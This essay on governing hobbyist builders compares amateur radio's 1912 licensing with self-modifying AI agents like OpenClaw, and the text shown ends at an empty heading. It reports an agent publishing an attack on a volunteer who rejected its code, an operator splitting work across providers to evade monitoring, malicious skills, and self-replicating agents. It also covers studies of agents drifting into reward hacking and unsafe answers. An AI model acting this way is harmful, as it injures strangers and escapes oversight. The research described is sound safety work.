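# Governing hobbyist builders of hazardous technology: amateur radio, rocketry, home biology and self-modifying AI agents

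## What is a self-modifying agent, and why compare its builder with a radio amateur?

Since the early twentieth century, people have built hazardous things at home out of interest: first radio transmitters, then rockets, and in the last two decades genetically modified microbes. A badly adjusted transmitter can drown out a distress call, and a rocket can land on someone else's roof. Governments, and often the hobbyists themselves, responded with licences, safety codes and limits on what sellers may supply. These measures differ considerably in how enforceable they are and how much they hinder invention.

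AI agents are the newest thing an amateur can build that can hurt a stranger. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. A *self-modifying agent* can also change its own instructions, memory, tools or the code around it. Here, an *agent builder* is an individual who builds or runs agents outside any company, university or other institution. An agent's *operator* is the person who sets it running and can stop it. At home, the builder and the operator are usually the same person.

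### OpenClaw

The best-known program for running an agent at home is OpenClaw. It was written by Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had spent thirteen years on a company that made PDF software. The first prototype took him an hour, according to Fortune (2026). He released the program in November 2025 as Clawdbot. Anthropic objected that the name was too close to that of its Claude models, and the project was called Moltbot for a few days before it became OpenClaw.

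OpenClaw is free software that uses an existing AI model as its "brain" and lets that model run commands and handle files, as the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard explains in Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. It is an example of a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools, a schedule and a loop in which to act. Users install the scaffold on their own machine, which programmers call self-hosting. Many use a small desktop computer that they leave on day and night. They then pick either a commercial model such as Claude, which runs on its supplier's servers, or an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download and run on their own hardware. They talk to the agent through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

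Users extend an agent with *skills*, folders that hold plain-language instructions for a kind of task and sometimes extra programs. An agent can search ClawHub, the project's skill registry, and install skills it lacks, or draft a new one when its owner describes the task. ClawHub held over 13,700 skills in March 2026, according to the UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine*. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the marketplaces together offered more than a million a few months later.

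It is harder to say how many people run OpenClaw. GitHub, the website where programmers share code, lets visitors mark a project with a star, but this takes one click, and the person who gives the star may never run the program. OpenClaw had about 116,000 stars around the end of January 2026, more than 360,000 in May, and roughly 389,000 in September. The September figure comes from ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026). Cochran (2026), writing for GitHub in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, reports that no project in the site's history has grown faster. The UN University centre writes of "millions of ordinary machines" without giving a count. One of OpenClaw's rivals, Hermes Agent, had 243,000 stars in September, so a rule that applied to OpenClaw alone would miss a large part of the hobby.

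### One cycle of a home-run agent

An agent spends most of its time idle. The scaffold runs in the background and waits for an event, which may be a message from the owner, a signal from another website, or a timer. OpenClaw's default timer, the *heartbeat*, goes off every thirty minutes and prompts the agent to work through a short checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. When a message arrives, a component called the gateway first checks whether the sender may talk to the agent.

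Suppose the owner has sent the request that Pirch and colleagues use as their example: put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The scaffold begins by assembling the text that the model will receive. It has to supply everything afresh, because the model itself keeps nothing from one session to the next. "You wake up fresh each session", reads the default instruction file, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*. Several of the files that go into the text appear in OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, a page of the project's documentation. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md the agent's persona and limits, and USER.md facts about the owner, while dated notes record recent days. The scaffold adds the conversation so far and a description of each available tool and skill. In a slightly simplified version of Pirch and colleagues' notation, the result is

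$$p = f(I, M, T, S, C)$$

where *p* is the opening text (the "system prompt"), *I* the identity and instruction files, *M* the memory, *T* the tools, *S* the skill descriptions, *C* the context of the current session, and *f* the scaffold's procedure for putting them together.

The scaffold sends *p* and the owner's request to the model. The model returns either a text reply or a *tool call*, which freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes as a structured request to run a particular tool with particular inputs. The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold checks the inputs against the tool's specification, runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model. In the weather example, one call fetches the forecast for the owner's town, whose name comes from the memory files, and a later call writes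 the spreadsheet. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the scaffold reaches its maximum number of steps.

The owner then gets a reply, and the scaffold saves the record of the run, a stage that OpenClaw's *Agent loop* calls "persistence". The agent can also write anything worth keeping into its notes, and the next session starts from those notes.

### What the agent can change about itself

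The formula helps distinguish two kinds of self-modification. An agent can alter *M*, *I*, *T* or *S*, which changes what the model will receive next time, or it can alter *f* or the loop around it, which changes the machinery.

An agent's memory changes constantly, and most of the changes are routine. OpenClaw keeps a daily log and a separate file of long-term notes. When a conversation gets too long for the model to process, the scaffold summarizes it. Pirch and colleagues warn that a tool's error or a sentence planted by an attacker can remain in the summary and influence the agent from then on.

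The agent's instructions sit in the same folder as its notes, which is also the working directory for its file tools. The agent can therefore rewrite its own rules with the same tool it uses for a shopping list. Since the scaffold loads AGENTS.md at the start of every session, an edit takes effect in the next one. Notes can also act as instructions. For example, a note that the owner dislikes being asked for confirmation works much like an order not to ask. Even an unedited instruction file offers limited protection, because it only guides the model's output, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override any security rule in it.

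New tools expand what the agent can do. Béchard asked an agent to transcribe some voice memos, and it downloaded transcription software from GitHub, installed it and did the job. Béchard then told it to set up whatever it needed to make phone calls, and some time later the phone rang. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the same pattern, in which the scaffold supplies some tools and a workspace, and the agents install or build the rest. Skills mostly belong in this category too, but they are complicated to inspect. A skill describes how to reach a goal, but the model picks the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can lead to different actions in different circumstances.

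The deepest of the four changes is to the scaffold's own code. Steinberger gave the agent access to its source code and documentation, and recalls in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* that when a user disliked something, "the agent would just modify its own software". The scaffold also contains the gateway, input checks and logs, so an agent that can edit it could in principle remove them. Pirch and colleagues found that in many agents of this type the model, tools, memory and file access all operate within one zone of trust, with no lower layer to enforce the rules. Operators who want stronger protection can use a wrapper such as Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent inside a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer) and makes some folders read-only.

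Retraining, unlike these changes, adjusts the numbers inside the model, usually billions of them, by running large amounts of data through it. An operator who rents Claude over the internet can't access those numbers. Someone with an open-weight model could retrain it, given the data and the hardware, but the ordinary cycle doesn't include retraining. The four kinds of self-modification change only text and ordinary code. They cost almost nothing, many take effect at the next session, and an owner who keeps a version history of the files can reverse them. They don't change the model's underlying ability. To raise that ability, the operator changes a setting so that the scaffold uses a newer model.

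Newer models are much more capable. The evaluation group METR compares models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the misreading that this is how long an agent can run unattended. On METR's largely software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. Horizons have grown exponentially, and that trend is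 more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human timings could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so hobbyists get most of this progress soon after the companies do.

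### Four ways to govern a hobby

A *licence* is the state's permission to do something that is illegal without it. A person gets one by meeting conditions such as passing a test. For example, an American must pass a written examination before transmitting on the amateur radio bands.

*Registration* only requires people to tell an authority who they are or what they run, without proving that they are competent. In the United States, for instance, owners of drones above 250 grams must give their details to the aviation regulator.

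Under *community self-regulation*, hobbyists write their own rules and apply them through clubs, codes, training and exclusion. American rocket clubs hold their members to a safety code and can turn away anyone who ignores it.

The fourth instrument, *supplier control*, is a limit that the provider of a needed input imposes, by choice or because the law requires it. For example, a company that makes DNA to order may refuse to produce a stretch of the smallpox virus's DNA. Suppliers often add *identity verification*, a check of the customer's identity document, sometimes with a photograph, before they give access. Supplier control can reach people unknown to any club or regulator, because everyone who needs the input has to get it from somewhere.

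### How far the comparison holds

Early radio amateurs wound their own coils and learned from magazines and each other. An OpenClaw user downloads a free program and, as the UN University centre notes, does not need to write any code. Neither had to demonstrate competence before starting. At least one of OpenClaw's maintainers found this alarming and warned people who cannot use a command line that the program is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely".

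Both hobbies can harm people who never agreed to take part. A spark transmitter interfered with other people's receivers within range. An agent with an email account and a web browser can reach almost anyone, and in early 2026 one called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Both hobbies have also produced real inventions. In the 1920s amateurs helped show that short waves, which professionals had thought nearly useless over long distances, could cross the Atlantic, and OpenClaw grew out of one man's hour of tinkering. Any rule strict enough to stop careless builders risks stopping inventive ones too. This is an old problem in governing hobbies, and a good reason to look at how earlier ones handled it.

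The comparison is weakest on copying. A second radio transmitter took about as much wire and labour as the first, and the antenna stood in plain view. The owner of an OpenClaw agent can move its workspace to another computer by copying a folder, changing a path in the settings and running a setup command, so officials who seized a machine could not be sure they had the only copy.

The operator of an agent also doesn't have to be present. Early radio amateurs sat at the key, but a heartbeat is meant to let an agent work while its owner sleeps. The UN University centre repeats stories of an agent that negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while its owner slept, and of another that filed a legal rebuttal to an insurer without being asked. The stories come without names and may have been exaggerated, but an agent would need only a timer, a mailbox and the cycle of model and tools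 to do what they describe. Self-modification adds a problem that radio inspectors never had. An agent can have new instructions and tools by the morning after an inspection, whereas a transmitter stayed the same until someone altered it.

In one respect, though, agents may be easier to govern than rockets or radios. An agent that runs on a commercial model depends on the supplier at every step, so the supplier can cut it off at any time, whereas a shop has no such control over a rocket motor it has already sold. This doesn't apply if the operator has downloaded an open-weight model.

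## What harm have home-built agents done?

The best-documented harm by an agent run from home is an attack on a volunteer programmer by one called MJ Rathbun. Security companies have also found hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, and in laboratory tests agents have become less safe as they added to their own notes and tools. Some harms are accidents that even a careful operator could miss, some come from operators who don't watch their agents, and some are intended. Rules need to account for these differences, because a competence test might make an operator more careful but won't deter someone who intends harm.

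### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Programmers download it about 130 million times a month, according to a press report that Longterm Wiki reposted. In February 2026 MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, used its own GitHub account to send the project a code change that was meant to make the library slightly faster. The developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the change answered a request the project had labelled "Good first issue", a tag for easy tasks. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib volunteer, recognised the account as an agent's and closed the submission because the project doesn't accept code from agents.

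The agent then looked into Shambaugh's coding history and personal information. On February 11 it published a roughly 1,100-word article on its blog accusing him of discrimination, and posted the link under the closed submission. Its posts from those days contained obvious factual errors, as Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent later published an apology, but the article stayed online.

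Using a method a reader supplied, Shambaugh reconstructed the account's activity on GitHub. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the article appeared eight hours after the activity began. Over the following days, the agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the article. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. They had told it to schedule its own checks for messages and new projects, and to blog about its work so that they could follow it without getting messages from it. Their messages to it were five or ten words long. When the agent reported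 a comment from a maintainer, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reaction to its article, they told it to act more professionally.

The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A provider monitoring for abuse would have seen only fragments of the agent's activity over the three days.

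By this account, the harm came from neglect. The operator says they neither ordered the article nor read it before it was published. But they had told the agent not to ask before replying to strangers, and its sandbox protected only the operator. They left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

### The instruction file

The operator published the agent's persona file, SOUL.md, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when it is right. The only firm rules are not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no *jailbreak*, the kind of contorted prompt people usually need to get around a model's training and make it misbehave.

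OpenClaw's default file has two lines about editing near the end. One is a request that the agent tell the user if it changes the file. The other, "This file is yours to evolve," is an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The operator therefore didn't need to come up with the idea of self-editing.

As a result, nobody knows for certain who wrote the combative lines. Some have spelling mistakes that look human ("Your a scientific programming God!"), while others read like a model's prose. The operator said they did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared, and that early on the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator supplied several lines and the agent added or changed others.

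*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) studied thirteen OpenClaw agents that did not have permission to write to their own SOUL.md files. The restriction was meant to prevent the "personality drift" that the paper says Shambaugh documented. The paper overstates Shambaugh's evidence, which showed only that a file might have drifted.

### Did anyone order the attack?

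Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent.

The argument that the agent acted on its own is based mainly on timing and style. Its posts, each about a thousand words long, appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. The agent's prose has the usual marks of a language model, while the operator's writing rambles and has spelling errors. The two also use different apostrophes, which suggests that the operator wrote their statement in a word processor. A single attack was followed by an apology, which is an odd pattern for a troll.

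However, the operator is anonymous and could have invented both the story and the file. They could also have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. They may have wanted attention. Money is another possible motive, since someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story going viral, though Shambaugh suspects unrelated opportunists. It is also possible that a person was posing as the agent. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

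The 59 hours make it very unlikely that a human did all the work by hand, but they don't show that the agent acted without direction. In a later interview in Actuarial Review, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that the article took only an hour or two of that time and that someone could have been steering for part of it. A single short message on Tuesday night would have been enough to direct the agent, and GitHub's records would not show it.

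Three kinds of record could settle the matter. The operator's timestamped messages to the agent would show whether anyone asked for the attack. A version history of SOUL.md would show who added each line and when. Shambaugh had publicly asked for one before the operator came forward. The model providers may also hold logs of what the agent received and wrote, though each would have only the part its own models handled. The operator released one undated copy of the file and their own recollections.

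Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether the attack was deliberate, because an agent that can make such an attack without being told to could also be told to make one. That is right about the danger to future targets. The distinction matters more to rule-makers, because closer supervision would have prevented an unattended attack but not a deliberate one.

### Malicious skills

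Thieves have also targeted the owners of home-built agents. In late January 2026 Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi, helped by his own OpenClaw agent, audited all 2,857 skills on the ClawHub marketplace. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious and 335 of those appeared to belong to one campaign. Most posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video summarizers, and led users to install software that stole passwords and wallet data. By February 16 Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700, so their share had fallen from 12% to under 8%.

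Other investigators got different numbers. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the security team Antiy CERT had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts by February 5, with 677 from a single account. Antiy CERT's total is higher than the one Koi reported eleven days later. The security firm Bitdefender, whose finding Unit 42 repeats, found that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious. The teams may have differed in what they counted as one skill, or in whether they included listings that ClawHub had already removed.

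To publish on the marketplace, an author needed only one instruction file and an account more than a week old. The marketplace did not check authors' identities.

Later counts are no more reliable, because the automatic scanners disagree, and no scanner's total can be taken as the number of malicious skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June. Three scanners had each given a clear verdict on 61,990 of these, and they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. Two reviewers then labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and settled their differences. Judged by these labels, the weakest scanner caught about 22% of the skills that deserved a flag and the best about 61%. The estimate applies only to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, and a flag meant that a skill needed human review, not that it was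 necessarily malicious.

Few ordinary users have left any sign of having checked the listed skills. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment, while 85% of the readable skills referred to sensitive powers such as running commands or handling passwords. Most of those skills are probably harmless, since a useful agent needs such powers.

### Automaton

MJ Rathbun had an operator who could have stopped it, but Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program from early 2026, is meant to run without one. Conway Research describes it as an AI that can "earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve", and defines an automaton as an agent with "no human operator required".

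When it first starts, the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet, obtains access to a model and begins to follow a "genesis prompt" from its creator. It pays for its own computing. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less urgent tasks, and at zero it stops. It can edit its own source code, install tools, change its schedule and write new skills while it runs. A successful automaton is meant to start a "child" by renting a new server, putting money in a second wallet and writing a new genesis prompt.

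The design has some safeguards. The program logs every change it makes to itself and limits how fast it can make them, and its creator has the right to inspect them all. It cannot edit its "constitution", a set of three ranked laws, the first of which forbids harm even if the agent cannot otherwise survive. Automatons also depend on a supplier, Conway Cloud, which runs them and sells them servers and access to commercial models without requiring a human account.

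The program has achieved much less. *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with the program's creator, reports that Wen said in February that thousands of automatons were running. He also said that they used up server credits within minutes, $1,000 at a time, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards to keep up. If his account is right, the automatons depended on his money to keep running. He was vague about which of them made money.

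*An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, by a programmer who writes as vmxd, describes one user's trial. The agent ran for 14 days, completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on its model and earned nothing. Many of the goals were sales documents that nobody had requested, such as "live proposal batch #265". vmxd had read the code and found the self-modification and its audit trail real and well made, but the agent had a wallet and no customers. This is a second-hand report of one run, but it gives figures, which Wen's claims about revenue lack.

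Agents have made more progress in copying themselves than in earning money. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a different system, EternalSeedBox, which pays for commercial servers in Bitcoin and runs each new copy of itself on one of them. Language models have also shown some ability to copy a service. In a test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), agents had to keep a service available on a cluster of machines while an automatic process kept shutting it down. Seven of 21 model set-ups moved the service to a new, separate deployment at least once, and the best did so in 70% of runs. However, the agents already controlled the cluster, and their instructions gave them a reason to move the service.

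*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues, based on components already available, that self-funding, self-copying agents are an "emerging possibility". Its condition is that revenue must exceed the cost of models, servers and fees, but the only Automaton run with published accounts earned nothing. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected to the aim itself, telling Wen that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs was bad for the world, ForkLog reports. His objection also applies to failures that cost little, since nobody is watching an automaton that works as intended.

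### Do self-modifying agents drift?

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they modify themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, they use the term *misevolution* for self-improvement that has harmful results nobody intended. They compared agents before and after changes to their memory, tools and workflow (the order in which an agent calls its models and combines the results). They also tested retraining, which most hobbyists don't do.

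In the main memory experiment, a coding agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote itself notes on what had worked. Shao and colleagues tested how it responded to requests for harmful code, both before it had any notes and with its notes available. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model itself had not changed.

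In a simulation, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of conversations and kept a memory of the ratings it received. It behaved well until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. An accident with a self-modifying agent could look like this. Nobody wanted the change, and an operator who inspected the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

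Agents also acted unsafely with tools they had built themselves. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to build a tool, while the second called for more care. Across eight models, the agents handled an average of 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, either because the tool had a flaw or because they used it without the necessary checks. The agents also rarely rejected malicious code written by other people. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of the 371 software projects it was offered that contained hidden malicious code.

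The workflow experiment comes closest to an agent that edits its own scaffold. Over 20 rounds, a program rearranged an agent's workflow to get better results on coding problems. The final version produced three answers and chose among them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful one.

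*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* repeated the memory and tool tests on eleven models available in early 2026. In the memory test, the agent saw a record of past actions and ratings before answering each of 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Ten of the models gave unsafe answers in at most 10% of the customer service cases without the record, and in 90% to 100% with it. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields, so drift through memory is not inevitable. But the same model used unsafe tools in 40% of the tool tests and accepted 86% of the malicious projects.

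Warnings in the prompt did not help consistently. A reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance of malicious projects to 3%, but only lowered the rate from 88% to 87% for Kimi-K2, an open-weight model. GPT-5.2 still gave unsafe answers every time in the customer-service cases.

One experiment on OpenClaw itself had the opposite result. In the same 2026 report, agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook and could rewrite their own SOUL.md. The researchers gave the file that one agent had edited to four open-weight models and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. All four models resisted slightly or clearly better than with the original file. Against the weakest, Qwen3-32B, 33% of the attacks succeeded instead of 53%. The edited file probably helped because the agent had picked up good habits from Moltbook, which was full of posts about security.

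The test used 30 attacks, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points, and two of the models improved by just one attack. It also measured how well agents resisted outsiders, not whether an agent would itself target a stranger, as MJ Rathbun did. Still, the test and the refund case together suggest that which way an agent drifts depends on what it reads and what earns it approval. Agents that started with a strongly security-minded SOUL.md mostly left it unchanged.

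### How many incidents have there been?

Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from this evidence. The laboratory percentages come from cases that researchers designed to expose failures, so they don't show how often an agent goes wrong in ordinary use. The number of home-run agents is also unknown. Even estimates of ClawHub's size differ. Xiong and Zhang reconstructed 33,399 listings for March 20, while the UN University centre gave 13,700 for the same month.

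The marketplace figures count malicious listings, not victims. Download numbers can't be used to estimate victims, because the attackers inflated them to push their skills up the rankings. Attackers may also use a stolen password months later, when its owner no longer connects the harm with a skill.

The MJ Rathbun case became known partly because of whom the agent attacked. Shambaugh had experimented with agents himself, identified this one as an agent before the article appeared, and wrote his reply the same day. Most people could not have done that, and a target who thought an angry human had written the article would have had no reason to report an agent.

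## Why were radio amateurs licensed, and what has the licence achieved?

A badly run radio transmitter immediately disturbs everyone within range, whereas a malicious AI agent skill can sit on a marketplace for weeks before anyone notices it. In 1912, after years of complaints about American amateurs from the US Navy and the telegraph companies, Congress made it illegal to run most transmitters without a licence. The licence still exists, so amateur radio offers more than a century of evidence on how licensing can affect a hobby.

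### Transmitters without rules

Until December 1912 anyone in the United States could put up a transmitter and use whatever wavelength and power they liked. From 1906 a cheap crystal detector made receivers affordable (Douglas, 1987, *Inventing American Broadcasting*). Boys made spark gaps from the brass balls on old bedsteads and transmitters from car ignition coils. Those with thirty dollars could buy a set that its maker guaranteed to work over 300 or 400 miles. By 1910 naval and commercial stations made up only 15 or 20% of all stations.

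Most of these stations used spark transmitters, which send out radio waves in short bursts that die away. The faster a burst dies away, the more widely its energy spreads across neighbouring wavelengths, and the harder it is for a receiver tuned to another station to shut it out. A careless amateur could therefore block another station's message without meaning to.

Some amateurs interfered with naval radio on purpose. In 1907, according to White's *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)*, the authorities could find no legal way to stop one who was jamming the station at the Washington Navy Yard. When the Navy's Boston station asked amateurs to keep quiet, one replied, "Beat it, you, beat it". Newspapers reported in 1909 that amateurs had hindered rescues at sea and sent fake messages about a wreck.

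The Navy's favourite example of amateur interference was the destroyer Terry, which radioed for help in a gale in early 1912. A naval investigator said in Electrician and Mechanic's *Navy to War on Wireless Novices* (1912) that amateurs around New York transmitted over the message for more than an hour and gave "impudent replies" when operators asked them to stop. Meanwhile the storm disabled the ship's radio, and the Navy never learned its exact position. The investigator estimated that there were more than 500 amateurs in and around New York, at least half of whom could transmit, and guessed from the weekend traffic that most were schoolboys.

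The investigator was campaigning for a licence law in the same interview. The Navy had caused part of the problem. Douglas cites a historian who found that amateurs had tuners before 1910, while the Navy went on using untuned or poorly tuned equipment for several years. At his 1910 hearings, Congressman Ernest Roberts presented cases of government and commercial operators interfering with each other and amateurs interfering with both, but nobody had the authority to make any of them stop.

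Some amateurs tried to police themselves. Chicago had an estimated 800 amateur stations in 1910, and White quotes one of their rules: "Don't interfere with commercial stations, or one day you will miss your antennae."

### The Radio Act of 1912

One cause of the Act was a treaty that predated the sinking of the Titanic. The United States had signed an international radio convention in Berlin in 1906 but had not ratified it, and in late 1911 the other members withdrew its invitation to their next conference. The Senate ratified the convention in April 1912, and the country then needed a law to carry it out. People often credit the Act to the Titanic, which sank that same month. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, rejects this because a Senate subcommittee had finished its work and sent the bill forward before the ship went down. The disaster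 did ensure that the bill passed.

Amateurs had fought earlier bills, some of which would have shut them down. But in 1912 only one amateur group, the Wireless Association of Pennsylvania, sent a representative to the hearing. It asked for only minor changes and promised to support the necessary controls.

The Act, which Howeth reprints in full, required a licence for any transmitter whose signals crossed a state line or could interfere with messages arriving from another state. It also required a licensed person to be in charge of the transmitter whenever it was in use. Receivers needed no licence. A private station that did no commercial business could not use a wavelength above 200 metres or feed more than one kilowatt into its transformer. The power limit was half a kilowatt within five nautical miles of a naval or military station.

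The wavelength limit moved amateurs away from ships, which used 300 and 600 metres. In terms of frequency,

$$f\ (\text{kHz}) \approx \frac{300{,}000}{\lambda\ (\text{metres})}$$

so amateurs had to stay at or above 1,500 kHz, while ships worked at 1,000 and 500 kHz. The original bill had set the amateurs' boundary at 1,000 kHz, right next to one of the ships' channels.

Congress also tried to make signals narrower by limiting the "logarithmic decrement" within each burst from a spark transmitter to 0.2. The decrement is the natural logarithm of the ratio between one swing and the next, so each swing had to keep at least $e^{-0.2}$, or about 82%, of the strength of the one before. Amateurs got some leniency, because the government could fine them for a badly adjusted transmitter only after testing it, notifying the owner in writing and allowing time to fix it.

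The penalties rose with the seriousness of the offence:

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Running a station without a licence | $500 fine and loss of the apparatus |
| Running it without a licensed operator in charge | $100 fine, two months in prison, or both |
| Breaking a technical rule, such as the wavelength limit | $100 for the owner and $25 for the operator; loss of the licence for repeated violations |
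| Wilful or malicious interference | $500 fine, one year in prison, or both |
| Sending a false distress call | $2,500 fine, five years in prison, or both |

The test was not very demanding. Applicants for a first-grade amateur licence answered written questions about their equipment and the law, such as "How can you tell if your antenna is radiating?" They also had to show that they could handle Morse code, usually at five words a minute. Anyone who lived too far from an examiner could get a second-grade licence without a test. In the first three weeks at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, 90% of applicants passed, an examining officer said in Electrician and Mechanic's *Wireless Operators Rush to Get Licenses* (1913).

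### Did the hobby collapse?

Histories of amateur radio often say that the Act nearly ended the hobby. Continelli's *The Wayback Machine*, a history for fellow amateurs, gives the usual figures of an estimated 10,000 stations before the Act and only 1,200 licences by the end of 1912. That would be a fall of 88%.

The comparison doesn't work because the Act took effect on December 13, 1912, so the requirement had been in force for less than three weeks in the period the second figure covers. Other accounts give almost the same number of licences, 1,185, for the first four months of 1913. Whichever period is correct, the number reflects how quickly officials issued licences to existing amateurs and is little evidence of how many had given up.

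The first figure is no more reliable. In April 1912 the Navy's investigator counted a little over 500 amateurs around New York. Nine months later Electrician and Mechanic put the number of stations around the city, "most of them amateur ones", at about 10,000, the same as Continelli's figure for the whole country. Douglas notes that the New York Times estimated several hundred thousand active amateurs nationwide. Some of these counts probably included people who only listened and never needed a licence. For 1916 Continelli gives 6,000 amateur licences and 150,000 receivers.

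Licence totals for the next few years also conflict, though every series rises. *License timetable* gives 1,200 for 1914, while another history gives more than 5,000 by that June. In 1922 the Commerce Department counted 15,495 licensed amateur stations (Radio News, 1922). The department had not expected so many. Its call-sign system, set out in the Bureau of Navigation's *Radio Stations of the United States* (1913), gave each of nine districts 598 two-letter combinations for ordinary amateurs. Officials thought these would "probably suffice" in most districts for some time, but by 1922 eight of the nine needed more.

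Some amateurs must have quit, though nobody counted them. Continelli writes that spark stations that had reached 250 to 500 miles managed only 25 to 50 on 200 metres, and that some owners had trouble getting their sets to work there at all. The evidence shows that the licence and the wavelength limit together did not stop the hobby from growing within a few years. It also weakens the story that officials chose 200 metres to kill amateur radio. White points out that Hugo Gernsback, who sold amateurs their equipment and championed their cause, claimed to have thought of the 200-metre rule himself.

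### Nine districts and a few inspectors

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Navigation enforced the Act through radio inspectors based in nine ports. The inspectors spent most of their time checking that ships carried working radios, according to White's *Early Government Regulation (1903-1941)*. By one estimate, about twice as many amateur transmitters were operating in mid-1914 as had licences, though some of the unlicensed ones may have been too weak to need one.

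A. W. Eaton, a Los Angeles amateur, tried that defence, arguing that his signals couldn't leave California or disturb any commercial station. A federal court convicted him in November 1914 because his signals could have prevented licensed amateurs nearby from hearing stations in other states. The Bureau of Navigation's *Radio Service Bulletin* publicised the case as a precedent. After the case, few stations in a city could safely claim to be exempt.

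In late 1915 two officials visited Los Angeles and reported amateurs for using long wavelengths or having no licence. The cases ended in fines and suspensions, and one penalty was cancelled. Between January 1915 and May 1916 the *Bulletin* recorded at least eleven fines and eight suspensions of amateurs around the country. Most of the offenders had no licence or had used wavelengths above 200 metres. One San Francisco amateur temporarily lost his licences for using false call signs and interfering with a ship's traffic.

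Suspension only works on people who have a licence and want to keep it. The department also used the licence as a reward. From 1915 it gave a limited number of experienced inland amateurs special licences for a wavelength of 425 metres, which carried much further. Its inspectors took account of recommendations from the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), so the league's good opinion had practical value to its members. Hiram Percy Maxim, an engineer in Connecticut, had founded the league in 1914 so that amateurs could pass messages across the country from station to station.

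Officials could also be flexible. In 1916 the Bureau praised the Atlanta Radio Club for its "spirit of cooperation", even though the club's president had written that many local amateurs were using wavelengths above 200 metres. The amateurs took care not to disturb anyone, and Atlanta is far from the sea.

The government's strongest power over amateurs was that it could close all their stations, regardless of how they had behaved. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, it ordered all amateurs to shut down their stations and take down their antennas. They could not transmit again until October 1919, and then had to apply for new licences.

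### How the Act failed

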